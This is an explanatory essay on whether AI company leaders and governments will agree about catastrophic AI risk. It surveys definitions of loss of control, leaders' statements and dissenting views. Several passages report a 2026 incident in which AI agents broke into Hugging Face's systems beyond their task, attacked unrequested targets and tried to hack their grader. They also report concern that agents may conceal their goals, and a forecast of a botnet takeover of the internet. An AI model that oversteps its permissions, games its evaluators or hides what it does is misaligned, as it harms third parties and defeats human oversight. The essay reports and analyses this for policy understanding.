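# Will AI developers and governments come to share a view of catastrophic AI risk?

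## What would it mean for decision-makers to share a view of the risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry in the early years of computing. Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies and a number of governments have discussed it openly, but they disagree about how large the risk is, what form it would take, and how much attention it deserves. Many hopeful forecasts about advanced AI assume that this disagreement will fade as the systems grow stronger, and that the people who build and govern them will see the same extreme danger and act together to avert it. They would have to agree about the danger before acting together, but they could also agree and still do nothing.

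### Misuse and loss of control

The risk takes two main forms. The first is misuse, which is harm that people do deliberately with AI, such as cyberattacks or help in making biological weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts how, in 2022, researchers took an AI system that proposed molecules for new medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. A list of molecules is still some way from a weapon, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. The report has firmer evidence on hacking, where criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in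 their operations.

Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act outside human direction and that nobody can readily stop or correct. A small-scale example occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the breach. The Panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. People halted the incident, and the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

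Whether that breach counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which was arguably true at Hugging Face for a while. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude the breach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers instead to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the subject still "lacks a common, clear definition", although both the EU code and a Californian law place duties on developers concerning it.

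Sources also differ on where misuse ends and loss of control begins. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a deliberate decision to release highly autonomous systems as one route to loss of control. So officials may mean different events when they say they fear "loss of control", or fear the same event but call it by different names.

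### Whose view counts

Very few people make the decisions that matter most. A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and their executives choose what to train and when to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote his newsletter *AI #195* (19 November 2026). The US and Chinese governments can each overrule the companies on their own territory. Bengio's essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) ranks China as the second AI superpower, after the United States.

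Some other states have influence over AI without leading its development. Bengio points out that the supply chain for high-end AI chips has very few players, which could help governments control who can train the largest models. This gives Taiwan and the Netherlands influence. The EU has influence because companies must follow its rules to sell there. Bengio argues that safety will require every country's participation in the longer term, but for now some governments' views matter far more than others'. An American president who badly misjudges AI will affect what developers build, while a government with no frontier developer, no chips and no large market could make the same mistake without any such effect.

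### Pichai's argument

The assumption that decision-makers will share a view of the risk is rarely stated. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, relied on it in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked him about p(doom), insiders' term for the probability that AI destroys human civilisation, and put his own estimate at about 10%. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai gave no number but answered that if the probability really were high, "at some point, all of humanity is aligned" on preventing the disaster, so more progress would follow. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk.

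The better-known version, that humanity is more likely to rally as the risk gets higher, is a paraphrase from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). It simplifies what Pichai said. He spoke of a point at which everyone lines up, but had just conceded that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity". The transcript also contains two versions of his closing words. In the full answer, he thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but in the clip that opens the episode, the words "that doesn't mean" come before that thought and reverse it. It is therefore uncertain whether he said the risk is high.

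The argument has some force. Danger does attract effort, and a risk that draws more effort as it grows is less frightening than one that does not. But a high risk will align humanity only if decision-makers recognize that it is high, and do so together and while there is still time. Pichai's "at some point" leaves all of this open. Fridman's response partly explained how it could happen, saying that people come together "as the threat becomes more concrete and real". If the danger stayed abstract until late, people would not come together in time.

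*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work). A page in its online supplement, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, treats Pichai's remark as one example of industry and government each staying calm because they expect the other to act. Yudkowsky and Soares report that people in the industry tell them regulation will fix the problem, while policymakers in Washington tell them the companies have their systems under control. They also pass on a policy adviser's impression, from June 2025, that Congress mostly did not believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence.

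These are anecdotes from committed advocates, and they predate the incidents of 2026. But the reasoning still weakens Pichai's argument, because a rising risk may not alarm anyone if everyone takes everyone else's calm as a sign that someone is dealing with it.

### Four levels of agreement

"Sharing a view" can mean at least four things. Decision-makers may agree that a danger exists, which danger it is, how likely it is, and how soon it may come. Agreement on the existence of a danger is the cheapest, and it settles surprisingly little. Suppose two governments sign this sentence: "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and governments should work to prevent it." Both sign sincerely. Their actual beliefs, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

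| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Does a danger exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Which danger? | Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen | AI systems escape human control |
| How likely is it? | 1 in 20 | 1 in 500 |
| How soon? | Within three years | After 2050 |

Suppose governments A and B sign the same broadly worded sentence about AI risk. Government A will want to keep powerful models away from outsiders, and may also want its own companies to move faster so that they can build defences. Government B worries about the systems themselves, whoever holds them, including those in A's best-guarded laboratories, but it thinks there are decades to do the research. Within a year, each could accuse the other of ignoring the sentence they both signed. Texts that need many signatures, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, tend to be worded this broadly.

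Differences over the kind of danger already show in how states set up their institutions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A mandate is only a rough guide to what a government believes, but it determines what the institution's specialists look for. Popular discussion obscures the difference because it uses "doom" as a catch-all for both bad actors with powerful AI and systems that escape human control, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains.

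Agreeing on likelihood is harder still, because there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Published estimates can look closer than they are because they cover different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a broader outcome than extinction. Other experts consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the dispute to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Someone can change their mind about one of these and keep the same overall estimate because of the other two.

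Which remedies make sense depends on how soon leaders expect the danger. Bengio notes that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. A leader who expects the danger in thirty years can start negotiating a treaty and wait, but one who expects it in three doesn't have time and will find that patience reckless. Likelihood and timing are also hard to separate in practice, since a probability of catastrophe means little without a time period.

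### Knowing that the others know

People can agree on all four points without knowing it. For example, the heads of two rival laboratories might each be privately convinced that the next generation of models could escape control. Each would delay the work if the other did, but not alone. If each concludes from the other's confident interviews that the other is not worried, both will continue, even though they agree about the risk.

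They lack common knowledge, a state in which each party holds a view, knows that the others hold it, knows that they know, and so on. The further levels of knowledge matter too. If the first executive confides in the second, the second knows of the fear, but the first still cannot tell whether the second took it seriously or would count on a delay. A declaration that both make in front of each other removes several of these doubts at once, although neither learns anything new about AI.

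Some testimony suggests that the AI industry is in roughly this position. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press while expressing fear in private. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), two colleagues who had not resigned backed the broader claim that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Three people from one company are a small sample. Critics also responded with the usual objection that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. People who suspect such motives can't tell from a public warning what the speaker believes.

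The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, was "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the severest risks seriously, according to its preamble. But the signatures can create common knowledge only of agreement with what the sentence contains, which includes no mechanism, probability or date.

### Five actors, one danger

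How likely is it that everyone who matters comes round? Take five actors, say three companies and two governments, and suppose that each will come to accept the danger with probability 0.8. The figure is illustrative. If the five make up their minds independently, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If five actors each have a 0.8 chance of being persuaded and they decide independently, the chance that all five are persuaded is about 0.33. Raising that joint chance to 0.8 would require a probability of about 0.96 for each actor. If instead whatever persuades one actor persuades them all, the joint chance is 0.8. Reality probably lies between full independence and this case. If there is an even chance that a single common cause settles the matter for everyone, and the actors otherwise decide independently, the joint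 chance is about 0.56.

The probability that all five actors accept the danger at once can also fall below 0.33. Suppose exactly one actor always holds out, perhaps because the alarm of the other four makes defection profitable, and each actor is equally likely to be the one. Each then still accepts the danger four times in five, but the five never all accept it at once.

The calculation assumes that all five are necessary, which is debatable because governments can compel companies. If persuading Washington and Beijing were enough, the probability would be 0.64 in the independent case. Moving together also raises the chance that all five *reject* the danger, from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 5.

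Much therefore depends on what links the actors' judgements. The obvious candidate is shared evidence. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all regions. Allies may also adopt a partner's definitions and tests because that takes less work than writing their own.

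But the same facts can support different conclusions. The UN experts offer two readings of the Hugging Face breach. The default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A minister can accept every fact in the brief, choose the first reading and respond by improving basic cybersecurity.

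Other forces make developers and governments less likely to share a view of the risk. Developers keep much of what they know about their models proprietary, so governments know less than the companies do. Rivalry does more harm, because a demonstration of what AI can do is evidence of both its danger and the advantage it offers. Bengio worried in 2024 that fear of an adversary's supremacy might outweigh fear of losing control of AI, because centuries of armed conflict have made the first fear familiar, while loss of control still seems speculative.

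A shared view could still be wrong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it recommends that institutions keep monitoring them. If that assessment is right, governments that agreed on loss of control as the main threat could take resources away from more immediate threats, because the same institutions have to divide limited resources among all of them. Leaders could just as easily agree in underestimating the risk. The mechanisms that produce consensus fastest also make it less informative, because if five governments all rely on one report, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what the report contains.

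Even a correct, shared view of the risk would not guarantee restraint. In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could step in to stop an AI danger that had got out of control. Axios quotes Vance as answering "I don't know". He was concerned that China might not pause if America did.

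## What have the leaders of AI companies said about the risk?

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI laboratories signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign, and according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), neither did Meta's leaders.

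Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. The statement took no position on where the danger would come from or what to do about it, so people who disagreed on those questions could all sign it. This makes it weak evidence of a shared view. It shows agreement at only the first of the four levels, that a danger exists. The comparison with nuclear war suggests how much attention the signatories thought the risk deserved, but the statement didn't commit them to doing anything.

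### Amodei, Altman and Hassabis after the statement

Amodei has been unusually willing to put a number on the risk. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation was between 10% and 25%. In 2025 he gave a figure of 25%, the top of that range, so his estimate had hardly changed in two years.

His view of the timing has changed much more. In a long essay in January 2026, which The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) covers, he wrote, "We are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Axios quotes passages on the dangers of attacks with "casualties potentially in the millions or more", authoritarian governments armed with AI, and AI companies themselves. Amodei admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to raise the last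 of these. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024.

By June 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, had convinced Amodei that AI's threat to cybersecurity was already real. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". That month he also argued that governments should be able to block models that fail safety tests, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

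In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He adds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it, which is true of Amodei's opening pages, at least. Amodei's argument is consistent with his 25% estimate, since a forecast can take people's likely choices into account. But it makes the estimate harder to use, because readers cannot tell how much care he assumes from his own company and from his rivals, or how far the figure would fall if everyone did as he asks.

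Altman has been less consistent. In a 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and proposed that the government license powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* was cheerful, though it still listed alignment, making AI systems reliably do what people intend, as a problem to solve. In September 2026 he warned that humanity could lose control of its future to AI.

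Altman's statements of 2023 and 2025 differ mainly over regulation, and someone can fear a technology but worry more about a licensing agency. The statements don't necessarily mean that he stopped believing in the danger and later started again. He has tended to avoid giving a probability of catastrophe, so it is hard to say whether his belief changed at all or only his emphasis.

Hassabis has changed his position least. In a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, he declined to put a number on the risk, calling it "definitely non-zero" and probably "non-negligible". He has long distinguished the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of losing control of systems as they become more autonomous. In the same interview, he gave even odds of AI having all the cognitive abilities of a human by 2030. This is a forecast of capability and does not cover whether or when disaster would follow.

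### The ban that company heads did not sign

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a second short statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, nor did Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models.

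Their absence is weaker evidence of their view of the danger than it seems, because the 2025 sentence combines a belief about risk with a remedy. In his November essay, Amodei explains why he opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes safe development is possible. Only the last reason concerns the size of the risk. The other two would apply even if he thought the danger considerably greater.

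That last belief, however, separates him from Hinton and Bengio. Under the 2025 statement, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it. Amodei wants developers to keep building, but more slowly, and to learn from each model how to make the next one safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. So the people who signed together in 2023 share a fear of extinction but disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

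### Nine hours in September

The companies came closest to a joint position on 12 September 2026. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier, and members of Congress were demanding action. That morning, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and he thought progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer. He had also studied the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was slight, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet,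 a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is a rare case of a company leader putting a date on a danger from AI. He estimated that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and more if AI became more powerful without guardrails. That would be a historic disaster, but far short of human extinction. Whether it amounted to a lasting loss of human control would depend on whether people could remove the botnet. Someone could therefore accept his forecast and still think extinction is decades away.

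The essay also explains why Amodei had not asked for a slowdown sooner. He thinks one made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so extra time is now valuable. On this account, Amodei believed in the danger all along but changed his view of how near it was and what researchers could do with a delay.

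Musk, Altman and Hassabis replied to the essay quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At about eleven, Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." At half past twelve, Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At seven in the evening, Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed working through.

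Musk's reply was the most surprising, but it was less of a conversion than Berkowitz (2026) makes it sound in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, although Berkowitz writes that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk launched xAI a few months after signing. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%, saying he probably agreed with Hinton. He has long said that the danger is real, but has mostly carried on building AI. His endorsement in September was three words long and did not show which of Amodei's claims he accepted. Berkowitz also points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres.

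Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a proposal by Amodei that was more modest than a pause. Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, and Amodei wrote that "progress will still seem fast".

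Before that Saturday, each of these men could suppose that his rivals would reject any slowdown. The public exchange let each see the others endorse one and know that they had seen him do the same, which private worry could not have done. Their support for a slowdown became close to common knowledge, although only as a general direction. Berkowitz notes that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

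The three endorsements should carry less weight than three separate judgements, because Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to one essay within nine hours, in a week when Congress was angry and the midterm elections were about seven weeks away. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Political pressure and real alarm would each have produced the same posts on the same day. Altman's and Hassabis's signatures from 2023 are better evidence of real alarm, because they signed when the politics were calmer and the systems much weaker.

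### Three executives at the Security Council

On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France convened. Bengio also spoke and called the dangers "real and imminent".

Altman told the Council that "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) lists what Amodei wanted from governments: an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing, loss of control, and misuse. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

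In his most quoted line, "We are at a crossroads", Altman was warning of a path on which power is concentrated, decisions are opaque, and people feel that AI is something "being done to them". People in such a world might be in no danger of extinction. Amodei had named a similar danger in January when he listed AI companies among the risks. So when leaders say that AI is dangerous, they are often worried about concentrated power as well as human survival, and the two concerns can call for opposite policies. Keeping the strongest models inside a few closely supervised companies may reduce the risk of an accident but increase those companies' power.

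Delangue argued throughout his speech to the UN Security Council that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI". He meant that powerful AI is unevenly spread among companies and countries, and between attackers and defenders of computer systems. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports his warning that frightening stories about AI lead to poor decisions. His company was the victim of the most serious incident so far, in which OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions against its systems. He and Amodei took opposite lessons from that incident, which suggests that such an incident is not enough to bring leaders to one view.

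Although Delangue and Altman rank the dangers differently, both wanted more disclosure. Delangue went further than Altman and wanted mandatory sharing of full records of what agents do in such incidents.

Altman also appealed to the Council for international cooperation, a version of the hope that Sundar Pichai had expressed as a prediction in 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that rival countries which "don't always like each other very much" have joined forces before when a powerful technology appeared, and that this "must be one of those times". The American delegation rejected his appeal at the same meeting.

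### The dissenters' arguments

Some of the most powerful people in the industry have never accepted the warnings. LeCun and Huang reject them most bluntly, while Zuckerberg accepts parts of them. Their reasons differ and need separate answers.

On the day of the 2023 statement, LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. His main argument was that it was premature to discuss how to make it safe until somebody had a basic design for AI even as capable as a dog. He thinks language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on a different kind of system. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the talk of an existential threat was "complete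 B.S.", and in a widely cited estimate he put the chance of extinction below 0.01%. LeCun does expect machines to surpass people eventually, but he thinks engineers can build the necessary restraints into them, much as they made jet engines reliable, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.

With his bacteria comparison, Amodei conceded much of LeCun's view of the models of 2023. But since then, at Hugging Face, language-model agents have pursued a goal for weeks, coordinated with one another and broken into a company's computers. They didn't need a desire to dominate anyone to do this, because breaking in helped them with a hard task. Whether such systems "really" plan may interest their designers, but it doesn't matter to a company under attack. LeCun could still reply that this is a long way from human extinction, and that language models will hit a limit before they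 get that far. The incident can't refute that reply, because it is about the limits of future systems. But the incident does undermine the advice that it is too early to discuss safety.

Advocates of open development ask who benefits when only a few companies hold the best models. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models, which anyone can download and run, would be safer than closed ones because many outsiders could examine them, and because large institutions could use them to hold off smaller groups with bad intentions. Delangue now has an example from his own team. When it tried to investigate the July attack with closed frontier models, their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked its requests, so the team used an open model, Nvidia's version of a system from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On the day Amodei's essay came out, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya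 accused him of making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

The example shows a disadvantage of closed models, but it doesn't establish the general conclusion. A company could fix this failure by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. An open model let Hugging Face set its own guardrails, but it also lets attackers remove them. And if a dangerous flaw is discovered after release, no one can recall the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg himself became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. Openness addresses concentrated power well but does much less to address loss of control, since an agent that ignores its instructions will do so no matter who has a copy of it.

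Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face with Delangue, also recommends open models for defence, but he warns against playing the attack down. He wrote about it in the Financial Times on 10 September, and 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文* summarises the article for Chinese readers. Wolf stresses that the AI models at no point treated deception or intrusion as unacceptable. He argues, in line with Amodei's views, that unless developers fix that, they are only adding layers of defence around a rotten core.

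Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the subject a distraction in the Guardian in October 2023. He said there were more immediate risks, above all floods of convincing misinformation on social media. The worry is reasonable, because legislators have limited time and a hypothetical catastrophe is more exciting than a biased hiring program. Hendrycks had already answered it in the 2023 press release, saying that societies must deal with present harms and also prepare for later ones. He pointed out that few people had been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.

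In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm, or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract the public. It does not show how they affect the time parliamentary committees give to each issue, and competition for attention is probably fiercest there.

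Huang thinks that pessimism makes AI less safe. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that respected people had done damage with a "doomer narrative" that frightened investors away from work that would make AI safer and more useful. By September he was telling AI companies to "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Huang is right that safety work needs money and capable models to study. Amodei answers that the same money also makes the models more powerful, and that since the summer their power has been growing too fast for the safety work to keep up. Running faster only helps if safety work speeds up by more than capabilities do, and Huang has not explained why it would.

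In September 2026, Zuckerberg refused to join the other leaders, but he did not dismiss the problem. He argued that "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so laboratories have a strong incentive to fix such agents. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, adds that he counted on legal liability as well. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his view that safety was up to each company. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports his view that a company with safety concerns could pause on its own.

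He is surely right about ordinary failures, since nobody keeps paying for an assistant that deletes the wrong files. But this incentive works through customers, and the victims of a catastrophe may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer of the agents that attacked it. And a customer who wants help with a cyberattack will prefer a model that does exactly what they ask. Liability covers more people, since outsiders can sue, but no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and the worst disasters would leave no survivors to collect damages. The market argument therefore gets weaker as the harm gets larger, and is weakest for catastrophic risk.

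### Where the leaders stand, level by level

| | Does a danger exist? | Which danger? | How likely is it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Loss of control, misuse, authoritarian power | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (2025), but the odds depend on choices | Takeover of the internet possible 6–12 months after September 2026 |
| Altman | Yes | Loss of control, misuse, concentrated power | No figure | Wants action now, but gives no date for a catastrophe |
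| Hassabis | Yes | Misuse and loss of control | "Non-zero" (2025) | Even odds of human-level AI by 2030 |
| Musk | Yes | AI that ends humanity | 10–20% (2024) | Endorsed slowing down in 2026 |
| Delangue | Yes | Unequal access to powerful AI | No figure | Already present |
| Zuckerberg | Accepts new safety concerns | Misaligned agents, which he expects markets to correct | No figure | No date |
| Huang | Dismisses talk of doom | Fear that holds back investment | No figure | No date |
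| LeCun | Not from current language models | None on the scale of extinction | Below 0.01% | Not before a new kind of system |

The heads of the leading American AI laboratories agree that the risk exists, and they did so before the incidents of 2026. The table shows much less agreement on the kind of danger, even among people who want a slowdown, and less still on its likelihood. Amodei's figure is at least 2,500 times LeCun's. The two figures describe different events, but no plausible adjustment for that would close the gap. Opinion has changed most on timing, mainly because one man changed his mind and others endorsed his conclusion without repeating his forecast.

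The disagreements also largely match what each person sells. Huang sells chips to everyone who trains models. Delangue runs the main platform for open models, which Chinese media reported in August that Nvidia was buying for $12.9 billion. LeCun is building an alternative to the systems he calls a dead end, and Amodei and Altman sell access to closed models that strict testing rules might protect from smaller rivals. These interests don't make any of them wrong, and a real slowdown would cost Anthropic and OpenAI money too. But the interests are a reason to doubt that more evidence of the kind these leaders have already seen will lead them to agree, because the Hugging Face attack gave almost all of them a new argument for what they already believed.

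## Do the companies' actions match their warnings?

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Someone selling a used car will say that it runs well whether or not it does. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because it costs the seller nothing, so it is weak evidence of what the seller believes. A one-year warranty is stronger evidence. Suppose it adds $300 to the price. A seller who knows the car is sound expects to spend about $50 on repairs and gain $250, while one who knows the gearbox is failing expects to spend $600 and lose $300. Only the first seller has a reason to offer the warranty, so offering it is a costly signal, an act that makes sense only if the actor holds the belief it expresses. Michael Spence made the idea famous in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where job applicants use education to prove their ability.

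However expensive an act is, it is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. If the warranty added $1,000 to the price, both owners would profit from offering it, so both would. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a sensible buyer would ignore the warranty as evidence. So when an AI company does something expensive in the name of safety, the act's value as evidence depends on how likely the company would have been to do the same if its leaders did not believe their own warnings.

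Sellers usually hide defects, so people tend to believe a seller who admits one. A carmaker that announces a fault in its brakes loses sales. But an AI company that warns its product might become powerful enough to end civilisation is also advertising the product's power, which may appeal to investors. The warning may also prompt governments to write rules, which the company can offer to help draft. A company could therefore benefit from giving the warning even if it does not believe it.

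### Is it marketing?

Critics made both accusations on the day the extinction statement appeared in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who had written that for someone in Sam Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the statement was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier gained a say in the writing of laws by asking for regulation.

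The warnings don't come mainly from people with something to sell, which suggests they aren't marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Altman's first warning predates OpenAI. If the warnings were marketing, executives should also sound calmer in private than in public, but the testimony on this is mixed. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said they sound more alarmed in private, while other insiders doubt that executives grasp how severe the risks are.

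The marketing theory also predicts that companies will stress the danger most when they are asking for money, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 tested this. In its prospectus, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The length of the risk section means little, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. Anthropic's section ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words without warning of human extinction.

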